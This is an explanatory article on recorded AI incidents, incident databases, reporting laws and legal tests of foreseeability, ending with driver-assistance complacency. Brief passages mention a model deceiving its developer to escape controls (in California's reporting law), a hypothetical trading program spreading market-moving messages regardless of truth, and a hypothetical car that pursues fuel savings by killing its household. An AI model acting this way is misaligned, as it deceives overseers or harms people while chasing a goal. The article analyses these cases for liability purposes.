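# Known failure modes of deployed AI systems and whether their harms were foreseeable

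## What a failure mode is and how failures are recorded

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes harm people. Driverless cars have hit pedestrians, chatbots have made up court cases that lawyers then cited to judges, and police have arrested people after face-matching software misidentified them. People also use AI systems to do harm, as when a fraudster clones the voice of someone's daughter. After such a harm, someone usually asks whether the company that built the system, or the authority that allowed it, should have foreseen it. To answer that, we need a way to describe failures and a record of when they happened.

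A failure mode is a recurring way a system goes wrong, described by its mechanism rather than by a single event. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Besides injury, harm includes psychological harm, lost money, damaged reputations and interference with civil liberties, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the rulebook for the best-known public archive of AI incidents. The developer is the party that builds a system, and the deployer is the party that uses it on others.

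An invented case shows the difference between a failure mode, which is a mechanism, and an incident, which is an event. A software company builds a chatbot, and a housing association puts it on its website. A tenant with a broken boiler asks how long tenants have to claim compensation, and the chatbot answers ninety days, when the real limit is thirty. The tenant claims on day fifty and loses £400. The failure mode is that a language model produces a plausible but unsupported answer, and it would be the same if the chatbot had given such an answer to a question about keeping a dog. The incident is this tenant's loss of £400. The software company is the developer and the housing association is the deployer, though one firm can be both. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which both builds ChatGPT and offers it to the public.

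Whether a harm looks foreseeable depends heavily on the level of description, meaning how generally one states the harm. Plenty of people could have predicted that a chatbot would eventually invent a rule and that somebody would rely on it, but nobody could have predicted which tenant would lose money or how much.

A failure mode need not involve a malfunction. Hoffmann reviewed more than 200 incidents and found six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on systems. The other three are errors by the AI, breakdowns in human oversight, and what Hoffmann calls integration harm, which is unintended damage from using a system in a particular setting.

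### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so if the housing association's rent calculator charges the wrong amount, someone can find the faulty line and fix it. A trained model's behaviour is learned. Its developer sets up a structure with up to billions of adjustable numbers, feeds it examples, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Nobody writes the model's errors, so there is usually no single line to correct. Developers find the errors mostly by testing, which covers only a sample of possible inputs. If testers put 3,000 questions to the chatbot and see no false answer, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a service that handles ten million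 conversations a day would fail ten thousand times a day. This assumes that the public asks the same sorts of questions as the testers, which it generally doesn't. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that evaluations before release check for failure modes someone has already anticipated, while real use brings attacks and purposes that nobody has anticipated. Still, a developer may know that some questions will draw false answers without being able to say which ones.

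### How an event gets into the record

The AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020, uses documents that are already public, mainly news stories but also court filings and regulators' notices. Anyone can submit one, and an editor reviews it. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to check whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped produce the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough.

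Under the but-for test, an AI system counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause, so the test covers a fairly wide range of cases. One record concerns a classified US National Security Agency network that failed while staff were installing security patches. It qualifies because AI-assisted research had reportedly prompted the patching. The rule for near misses is tighter, because something outside the system must have prevented the harm. It is a near miss if a neighbour shows the tenant the printed rules on day twenty-nine, but usually not if the chatbot's own filter blocks the false answer.

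The archive's editors leave out benchmark failures, routine outages and forecasts. They file a paper that demonstrates a weakness in a class of models as an "issue", separate from the incidents, so someone has to match warnings to harms by hand. The editors don't judge whether the reports they file are true, and they often use "reportedly" and "allegedly" in titles because many entries rest on a lawsuit or a single news story.

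The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and of hazards, where harm has yet to happen. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, adds that algorithms also classify the harm, and that each entry takes its headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic.

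The third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, is closer to the first in method. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe both as voluntary and crowdsourced, with the public submitting alleged incidents and the organisers filtering them. AIAAIC's definition includes events that only potentially cause harm, but they must have become public.

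### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event into one incident. If a chatbot misleads a tenant, five newspapers cover the tenant's loss, and the tenant then sues, the database holds one incident with six documents attached. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses a March 2025 download of the database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. If the same chatbot misleads a second tenant in the same way, editors can file that event as a "variant", which requires the same system, similar causes and similar harm. They can also give it its own incident number if merging the two would hide something important.

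Real events often don't divide neatly into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since some families lost children to foster care. The editors grouped all the families under one entry, Incident 101, instead of giving each family its own. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), however, gives separate numbers to two reported crashes in March 2026, in which delivery robots from different companies hit Chicago bus shelters two days apart. Both choices are defensible, but a total of such entries has no clear unit.

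### What records based on the press miss

Harms that journalists don't hear about are mostly missing from incident archives. Atherton and McGregor expect their own archive to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations or in everyday administration. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented for the same reason. Some harms, such as the gradual effect on students of relying too heavily on AI, are never distinct events.

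The database's contents also depend on where its editors choose to look. Between May and July 2026 it gained a cluster of entries from Kosovo, most of them about allegedly fake political videos. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election media prompted editors to search back through the local press. They found incidents that had received little or no attention abroad, and there is no obvious reason to think other small countries have fewer.

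For judging foreseeability, the lack of detail in each record is probably a bigger problem than the incidents that go unrecorded. Press stories seldom explain how a system failed or what its developer knew. The database invites developers and deployers to respond, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began. They contrast this with the first time an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published their findings in that case, and a later researcher was able to identify twenty-four separate sources of risk. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts can't be recovered, for instance when a company never kept adequate logs.

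### Reports that the law requires

Several governments now oblige companies to report, which in principle gets round the press. The duties differ a good deal.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash-reporting order | Crashes above a severity threshold with an automated-driving or driver-assistance system in use | Five days for the most serious; monthly for lesser crashes of automated vehicles | June 2021, amended June 2025 |
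| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, using California's definition | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |

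The two state laws cover very few of the incidents in the public databases. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California counts four things as a critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its learned numbers) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The tenant's £400 falls far below that threshold, as do a false arrest and an ordinary voice-cloning fraud. However, the deception clause makes some events reportable before anyone is hurt, unlike the EU definition. New York's deadline applies to developers with more than $500 million in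 annual revenue, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026).

The European definition is broader in another way, as it includes breaches of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory system could therefore trigger a report without causing physical injury. But the definition applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for those systems to the dates in the table. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as hiring and policing, and the later one to AI inside regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

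A legal duty to report failures also works only if the company notices them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Wei and Heim, who looked at incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, add that the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering what went wrong. They suggest separate systems for learning from failures and for punishing them, because few systems do both successfully.

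### Why rising counts do not measure rising risk

By November 2026, the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached at least 1836, the entry for the National Security Agency outage, according to its *Large language model developers* page. The number of live records is probably a little lower, since editors retire duplicates. The OECD monitor displayed a total of about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. That is roughly nine times as many, and most of the gap presumably comes from differences in method. In Ledford's comparison of how the two trackers cover harm to workers, the monitor returned 600 incidents for the United States alone over nineteen months, while a keyword search of the whole AI Incident Database, then sorted by hand, yielded 57. About a quarter of the monitor's entries at that time were future threats.

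The numbers are certainly going up. The AI Incident Database added 101 entries between August and October 2025, as Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, recorded, then 108 in the following three months, and 148 between May and July 2026. At least 218 more have followed since. To see what this can tell us, it helps to write the count as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the record

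If use triples, the risk in each use halves, and the share of harms that gets recorded doubles, the number of recorded harms still triples. Nobody has good figures for use or for the share of harms recorded, so nobody can calculate the risk per use from the count. Harm per use could also be rising. If use grows fast enough, total harm can grow even as each use becomes safer.

Late entries, changes in method and missing data on use also distort incident counts. Incident 1476, a Maryland arrest that police allegedly based on a facial-recognition lead, happened in June 2021 but entered the database in 2026. The OECD's description of its earlier procedure shows that it changed its method in November 2024, so its counts before and after may not be comparable. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that they have fallen relative to use, because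 news coverage doesn't measure how much AI is used. Even the American crash reports, which companies must file, don't include the miles driven needed to calculate a crash rate.

One solid entry in records of this kind is enough to show that a failure mode exists and that someone had documented it by a certain date. The records rarely show what a company knew. Hoffmann notes that many incidents lie somewhere between honest accident and reckless disregard, and that outsiders generally can't see the internal decisions they would need to tell the two apart. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors about hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known, and ask them to keep track of what was known at each stage.

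Doing the same for a failure mode means going beyond the incident record to research papers, company documents, court files and regulators' letters. Courts have their own tests for what a party should have foreseen, but four factual questions come first:

1. Was there a published warning, a dated public document that described the failure before the harm, and at what level of description? "Chatbots invent facts" and "tenants will miss claim deadlines because a chatbot invented them" are both warnings, and the second is far easier to act on.
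2. Did the developer or the regulator have notice, meaning that someone had told them of the danger or they had seen it happen? An earlier complaint from another tenant would count. A paper that nobody at the company had read would not.
3. Was a precaution available at the time that would have made the harm less likely or less severe, such as having the chatbot quote the association's actual rules?
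4. What did the developer, the deployer and the regulator then do?

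## How courts and regulators decide what was foreseeable

Courts judge AI harms mostly with tests they developed in cases about trains, barges and cars. In the United States, injured people usually sue for negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. The injury must also be closely enough connected to the breach for liability to be fair, a requirement called proximate cause. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) explains that courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause, but use it differently for each.

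### Duty

The best-known case on duty of care is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. A railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a parcel out of the passenger's arms. The parcel contained fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing farther down the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed Palsgraf no duty, because nobody could have predicted that dropping an ordinary-looking parcel would endanger someone so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes everyone a duty not to create unreasonable risks, and that courts should limit liability through proximate cause.

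The judge decides duty as a question of law, while the jury usually decides breach and proximate cause. If foreseeability is part of duty, the judge can end a case on that ground before a jury hears any evidence.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and professors, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Its Third Restatement of Torts removes foreseeability from the question of whether a defendant owed a duty of care, on the ground that foreseeability depends on the facts of each case, which juries should weigh. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have taken the same approach and, according to Abungu, courts in Kentucky and New Mexico later did too. The Kentucky court wanted judges to dismiss fewer claims before trial.

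Most states have not followed. In a 2011 study, the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi reviewed the case law of every American jurisdiction and found that courts in almost all of them considered foreseeability when deciding whether a duty existed. But the courts disagreed about what had to be foreseeable. Some looked at the harm, some at the harm to the plaintiff, some at the risk, and some at foreseeability in general. Abungu thinks little has changed since.

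For AI cases, Abungu sorts the states by how easily a plaintiff gets past this stage. Oregon courts in effect presume foreseeability. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let strong policy reasons defeat it. Courts in states such as New York look closely at the facts of each case, the hardest approach for plaintiffs. New York is a bit hard to place because Abungu also cites its lower-court decisions among those that leave foreseeability out of the duty question.

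### Breach

A defendant breaches a duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The standard formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner owes a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L):

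B < P × L

*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) notes that courts in other common-law countries use this reasoning less openly. Those courts often count the social usefulness of the conduct as part of the burden of taking a precaution, which makes the precaution harder to require.

Abungu's main example is an invented hospital where an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through a series of its own actions, schedules treatments and assigns operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. Suppose the hospital could have paid $60,000 a year for a nurse to confirm every such postponement. Suppose also that without the nurse there was a 2% chance each year of a fatal mistake, that the nurse would have caught three-quarters of these mistakes, and that a court values a death at $10 million.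 The nurse would have reduced the expected loss by 0.02 × 0.75 × $10 million, or $150,000 a year. Since this is more than the nurse would have cost, the hospital was negligent. If the chance had been only 0.2%, the reduction would have been $15,000, and the hospital could reasonably have done without the nurse.

The calculation can differ for the developer. Suppose it supplies 400 hospitals and could have spent $500,000 to add a rule stopping the agent from postponing cardiac emergencies. If the rule is as effective as the nurse, it saves $15,000 a year per hospital even at the lower risk, or $6 million in total. The developer may therefore have a duty to guard against a risk that any single hospital could reasonably accept.

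Foreseeability enters through P and L, the probability of harm and the size of the loss, which must be what a reasonable defendant would have estimated at the time. Notice matters so much because it can change those estimates. Complaints from other hospitals, for example, might have raised a reasonable estimate of the risk from 0.2% to 2%. A developer that never tested its agent can't simply rely on a low guess, because a cheap test is itself a precaution it could have taken.

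Juries rarely do this calculation. Judges direct them to weigh the likelihood of injury, its severity and the available precautions. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Courts also insist on judging defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, though experiments on hindsight bias suggest that people find this hard.

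### Proximate cause

A careless defendant is not liable for every remote consequence. Under a 1983 Connecticut decision, the injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, or the victim was outside the group foreseeably at risk.

Courts have found harm foreseeable under this test even when it followed a very odd chain of events. Abungu cites one such case in which a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi ran into a building and loosened a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Jurors' sympathies may also influence these decisions. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, cites psychological research in which people rated an outcome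 as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child or a disabled person.

### One death at three levels of description

None of these tests settles how generally to state the harm, and in the hospital case that choice can decide who wins.

| Level | What the developer would have had to foresee | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | An autonomous agent may injure someone | Foreseeable, so the claim gets past the duty stage |
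| Middle | A scheduling agent may rank an urgent patient too low, and the delay may be fatal | Probably foreseeable, depending on tests, complaints and published warnings |
| Exact | This agent's planning would interact with this hospital's data in a way that postponed this patient | Unforeseeable, so the claim fails, possibly before trial |

Plaintiffs will argue for the broad description and developers for the exact one. Abungu expects a developer to say that the mistake came from an interaction between the agent's algorithms and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. Abungu thinks the developer could win with this argument before the case reaches a jury in states that look closely at the facts.

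If a harm is described very broadly, almost every injury is foreseeable, but a developer learns nothing about how to prevent one. If it is described exactly, almost no accident is foreseeable, including ordinary car crashes, since nobody knows in advance which driver will skid on which bend. A sensible way to choose the level of detail is to ask whether more detail would have changed what a careful developer did. A rule against postponing cardiac emergencies works whatever quirk in the data confuses the agent, so the quirk shouldn't matter. If a hacker had changed the list, that detail would matter more, because preventing tampering takes a different precaution.

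Courts struggled to decide what was foreseeable long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which Abungu cites as an example of a claimant-friendly approach, workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The worker lost because England's Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. It is hard to find a difference between the two cases that a developer could use to predict how a court will rule.

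### Product liability

A plaintiff can also sue over a defective product. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn (Selbst, 2020, *Negligence and AI's Human Users*). A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from its intended design, as when a soda bottle explodes, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. Design defects and failures to warn matter more for AI, because a model that invents a fact is usually running as its developer built it.

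Courts judge designs by one of two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This test is hard to apply to new technology because few patients have a settled idea of how safe a scheduling agent should be. Under the risk-utility test, which resembles the Carroll Towing calculation, the plaintiff typically has to identify a reasonable alternative design and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The rule protecting cardiac emergencies would be an obvious alternative design.

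Sellers also have to give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks, and specific warnings help most. If staff are warned that the agent misranks patients whose records lack a recent test result, they know whom to check. But more warnings aren't always better. Selbst describes medical software that gave so many drug-interaction alerts that doctors began to ignore them.

American courts are still working out when AI software counts as a product. A federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and in *Benavides v. Tesla* a jury rejected Tesla's attempt to put all the blame on the driver. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) adds *Nazario v. ByteDance*, where a New York trial court allowed product-liability and negligence claims about algorithmic design to proceed. The ruling means only that the claims could succeed if the plaintiff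 proves the facts. A company's own files are often important to that proof. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of hazards the manufacturers knew about or could have known about.

Some lawyers doubt that fault is the right basis for liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would make developers strictly liable, as the law already does for activities such as blasting. Courts would then not need to decide whether a developer took enough precautions, but they would still need to decide whether the risk was foreseeable. Under the Third Restatement, this kind of strict liability applies only where a foreseeable and highly significant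 risk remains despite reasonable care. The rule also excludes activities in common use, which could include chatbots.

### The European rules

In the European Union, the AI Act sets out which risks developers must anticipate before they sell a system, and liability law determines who pays if the system causes harm. Once the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, developers of those systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, test the systems before release and keep the risk assessment up to date.

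The developer must also evaluate "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 of the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose surgeons notice that the hospital's agent gives earlier slots to patients marked "urgent", and start marking everybody urgent. Anyone who has worked in a hospital could predict this, so if the agent counts as high-risk, the developer must plan for it even if the instructions forbid it. A scheduling agent might count as high-risk under the rules for medical devices or as a form of emergency patient triage, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Falsifying records in order to kill a patient would probably fall outside the definition of foreseeable misuse.

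The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to trust the output too much. That makes it difficult to argue later that nobody could have expected an overseer to stop checking. American vehicle regulation is similar. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a safety defect can include failures caused by owners' abuse, if the abuse is reasonably foreseeable.

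The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products, and therefore nearly all the incidents recorded so far. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of personal data. It would not help the tenant who lost £400 by missing a deadline, because that loss is purely financial.

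A manufacturer can also use unforeseeability as a defence. It is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps updating a model still controls it, so knowledge gained after launch also counts. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a published warning can defeat the defence even if nobody at the company had read it. Member states may withhold the defence under certain conditions.

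It is less clear how specific that knowledge must be. An English judge considered the question in 2001 in *A v National Blood Authority*, under the old directive, which contains much the same defence. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but they did not yet have a test that could find the infected bags. The judge still rejected the defence because the general risk was known. The ruling doesn't bind European courts, but if they read the new directive in the same way, a developer could not excuse an invented fact by saying that no test would have revealed that particular answer.

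The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Each member state still sets its own negligence law. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) reports that an attempt to harmonise tort law stalled because the member states could not agree.

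### Do AI errors strain the tests?

Many legal scholars worry that unpredictable AI will leave injured people without compensation. Selbst applies this argument to users, such as doctors who follow a tool's recommendation. A diagnostic tool is useful because it finds patterns that doctors can't, so a doctor often can't tell a good recommendation from a mistake, whereas a person can see that a driverless car is about to hit something. If it was reasonable for the doctor to use the tool, the doctor can't be negligent for missing an undetectable error. The patient then gets no compensation unless courts make users pay for every error, which would be strict liability.

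Making models easier to interpret only sometimes helps people spot their errors. Selbst describes a model for predicting pneumonia deaths that had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, probably because they sought and received treatment sooner. The researchers had built the model so they could inspect it, and they noticed the problem. But Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link.

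Selbst concedes, though, that when a diagnostic tool fails, the category of harm, the risk and the likely victims are all foreseeable under current doctrine, since misdiagnosis harms patients with or without AI. The difficulty is that the user can't prevent the particular error. That difficulty is much smaller for a developer, who can run the tool on thousands of past cases and guard against errors as a class.

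The concession also depended on the tool having a single purpose. Selbst discusses law professor Ryan Calo's hypothetical hybrid car, which is given the goal of saving fuel and runs its engine overnight in the garage, killing the household with exhaust fumes. Selbst dismissed this as unrealistic because cars only drive. That answer works less well for the agents Abungu describes, which operate websites, write code and book flights. Selbst acknowledged that more general systems might make categories of harm harder to foresee, but added that they might also make them easier to foresee, because a developer who knows that a system could do almost anything may have to expect almost any kind of harm.

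*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) focuses more on a system's creators. In one of its examples, someone tells a trading program to maximise profit, and the program teaches itself to repost messages that move the market, whether or not they are true. The designer neither intended this nor could have foreseen it, so a law that depends on intent would almost never apply. According to Abungu, Bathaee extends the point to negligence by asking how a "reasonable person" could foresee what the system's own builders can't. This doesn't follow, because intent requires someone to have had a particular result in mind, while negligence requires only a foreseeable kind of risk. Bathaee even says that failing to prohibit such trading would probably be the result of negligence.

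Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that some AI failures are legally unforeseeable. They propose a fund, paid for at least partly by the industry, for victims who would struggle to win in court. Their examples are an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them and another that labelled a slightly altered school bus an ostrich. Both come from published experiments, so by 2020 they were better evidence that such failures could be foreseen than that they couldn't. The fund might still help people who can't afford a lawsuit.

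Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, whose views Abungu summarises, take the other side. Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Herbosch thinks that negligence law needs some refinement but no overhaul, and that it is enough for a reasonable developer or user to have foreseen the category of harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise holds that existing negligence and product-liability law supplies the basic tools. This seems to describe accurately how courts treat breach. But someone still has to decide how broadly to define the category, which could be "injury by an AI agent" or "death from a wrongly postponed operation".

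### Did developers choose the unpredictability?

Abungu's reason for drawing the category broadly is that engineers always decide what to leave out of a problem. In an example Abungu takes from Selbst and two co-authors, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers similarly choose large neural networks over models that people can interpret, because the networks perform better, and choose to let agents act without asking. In Abungu's view, a developer who made these choices shouldn't be able to escape liability by pleading that the system was unpredictable.

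Abungu would therefore change the duty stage and leave breach and proximate cause as they are. In states that look closely at the facts, judges would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). In states that presume a duty, only extraordinary reasons such as national security could defeat it.

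Abungu answers the objection that opacity is a property of the technology, and not anyone's decision, by arguing that more thoughtful design could reduce it considerably. This is only partly convincing, because a simple decision tree can't hold a conversation or write software, so for many products the alternative to an opaque model is no product. Abungu's case is stronger on autonomy, because a developer can keep the same model and require a person's approval before it postpones an operation. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, separates harms that come from human design from harms that come from an AI's own judgement, but if Abungu is right, letting the system exercise that judgement was also a design decision.

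Developers might also point to their large investments in interpretability research. Abungu calls this work reactive and says it comes second to performance. That is partly a claim about motives, which courts don't need to settle. They have to decide whether the developer used the available precautions in the product that caused the harm, and research doesn't make a product safer until the developer applies it to that product.

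Pointing out that the whole industry builds systems the same way is a weak defence. Abungu argues that a common practice can still be careless, and this is well-established law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although tugs did not generally carry them. A developer would have a stronger defence if it could show that no safer design was feasible.

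Another problem, according to the law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that imposing a duty without regard to foreseeability won't make anyone take more care, since people can't guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu responds that foreseeability would still count in deciding breach and proximate cause. This is true, but it also means the reform is modest, because the developer of the hospital agent could still tell the jury that nobody could have anticipated the interaction with the hospital's data.

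Still, getting to a jury helps a plaintiff a great deal. If a judge dismisses a claim at the start, the plaintiff may never see the developer's internal tests or earlier complaints, which are often the best evidence of notice. But under the proposal, careful developers would face more long lawsuits. Abungu thinks the worry about chilling innovation is overstated because the proposal covers only personal injuries from autonomous agents.

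### When several parties share the knowledge

So far the hospital case has had one developer, but in practice one company might train the model, another might build the scheduling agent on it, and the hospital would use the agent. The first company knows that its model makes mistakes but may not know that anyone uses it to schedule surgery. The second knows the agent's purpose but not the state of this hospital's records. The hospital knows its records but not how the model handles gaps in them. Each could honestly say that it didn't foresee the death, although together they had the information needed to foresee it.

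In *Locating Fault for AI Harms*, Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor address this problem of the "value chain", the series of parties who build, adapt and use a system. They propose a systems theory of fault, which considers how the parties' decisions combine to produce a hazard. Under this theory, it matters whether the developer explained the model's known weaknesses, whether the builder tested the agent on realistic records, and whether the hospital reported near misses.

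*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that a general kind of foreseeability helps to establish a duty, but points out that it doesn't determine how a court should split fault among several parties. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) suggests that agents make this harder because they weaken both the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms. Courts can usually allocate responsibility when either is present. When both are weak, the nearest human may end up with the blame. Selbst borrows the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes responsibility for a system they barely controlled.

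### Who has a reason to look

Rane argues that the parties best able to foresee AI harms currently have the least incentive to do so. Users can't reliably predict how a system will behave, partly because they assume it thinks like a person. Developers could learn more, but that takes time and money. Kolt (2024) similarly argues that the market leads developers to put capabilities first and underinvest in safety.

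Liability law can discourage developers from testing their systems. If the developer of a hospital agent tests it on incomplete records and finds that it misranks patients, the results are evidence that the developer knew about the problem. If the developer never runs the test, it can say that it didn't know. Defendants are also responsible for what they should have known, but in practice the plaintiff has to show what the missing test would have found, and may not have access to the version of the model that made the mistake.

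American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to the defendant when a missing precaution would also have provided evidence of what happened, and Abungu wants the same logic to apply to AI. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), one of the cases Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a precaution, so California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of one had not caused the deaths.

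Rane would rather have regulators require tests before release and make developers disclose the results. Courts could then use those results to judge what each party knew or could have known. The EU has adopted parts of this approach. The EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence should discourage secrecy, but a developer that ran no tests has no results to withhold. The AI Act's duty to test addresses that gap, though only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027.

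## Driver-assistance systems and inattentive drivers

Many new cars can hold their lane and control their speed, but the driver still has to watch the road, notice what the system can't handle, and take over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2 automation. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control that slows for the car ahead with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer.

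Drivers stop watching the road because the system usually works. Suppose the driver has to intervene once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to do so about once a year, without warning, after months in which watching the road made no difference. If the driver had to intervene every ten miles, they would keep watching. So making the system more reliable can make drivers less attentive, which psychologists call automation complacency. This complacency also contributed to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

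### How late is too late

Suppose a car on Autopilot is travelling at 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) and doesn't react when a stopped fire engine comes into view in its lane, five seconds (156 metres) ahead. An attentive driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 47 metres before braking. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 70 metres, so the car stops about 40 metres short of the fire engine.

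Now suppose the driver is reading a message and looks up three seconds after the fire engine comes into view. The car has 63 metres left and covers 47 of them before the driver brakes. It hits the fire engine at about 62 mph. To stop in time, the driver would have had to look up within about 1.3 seconds.

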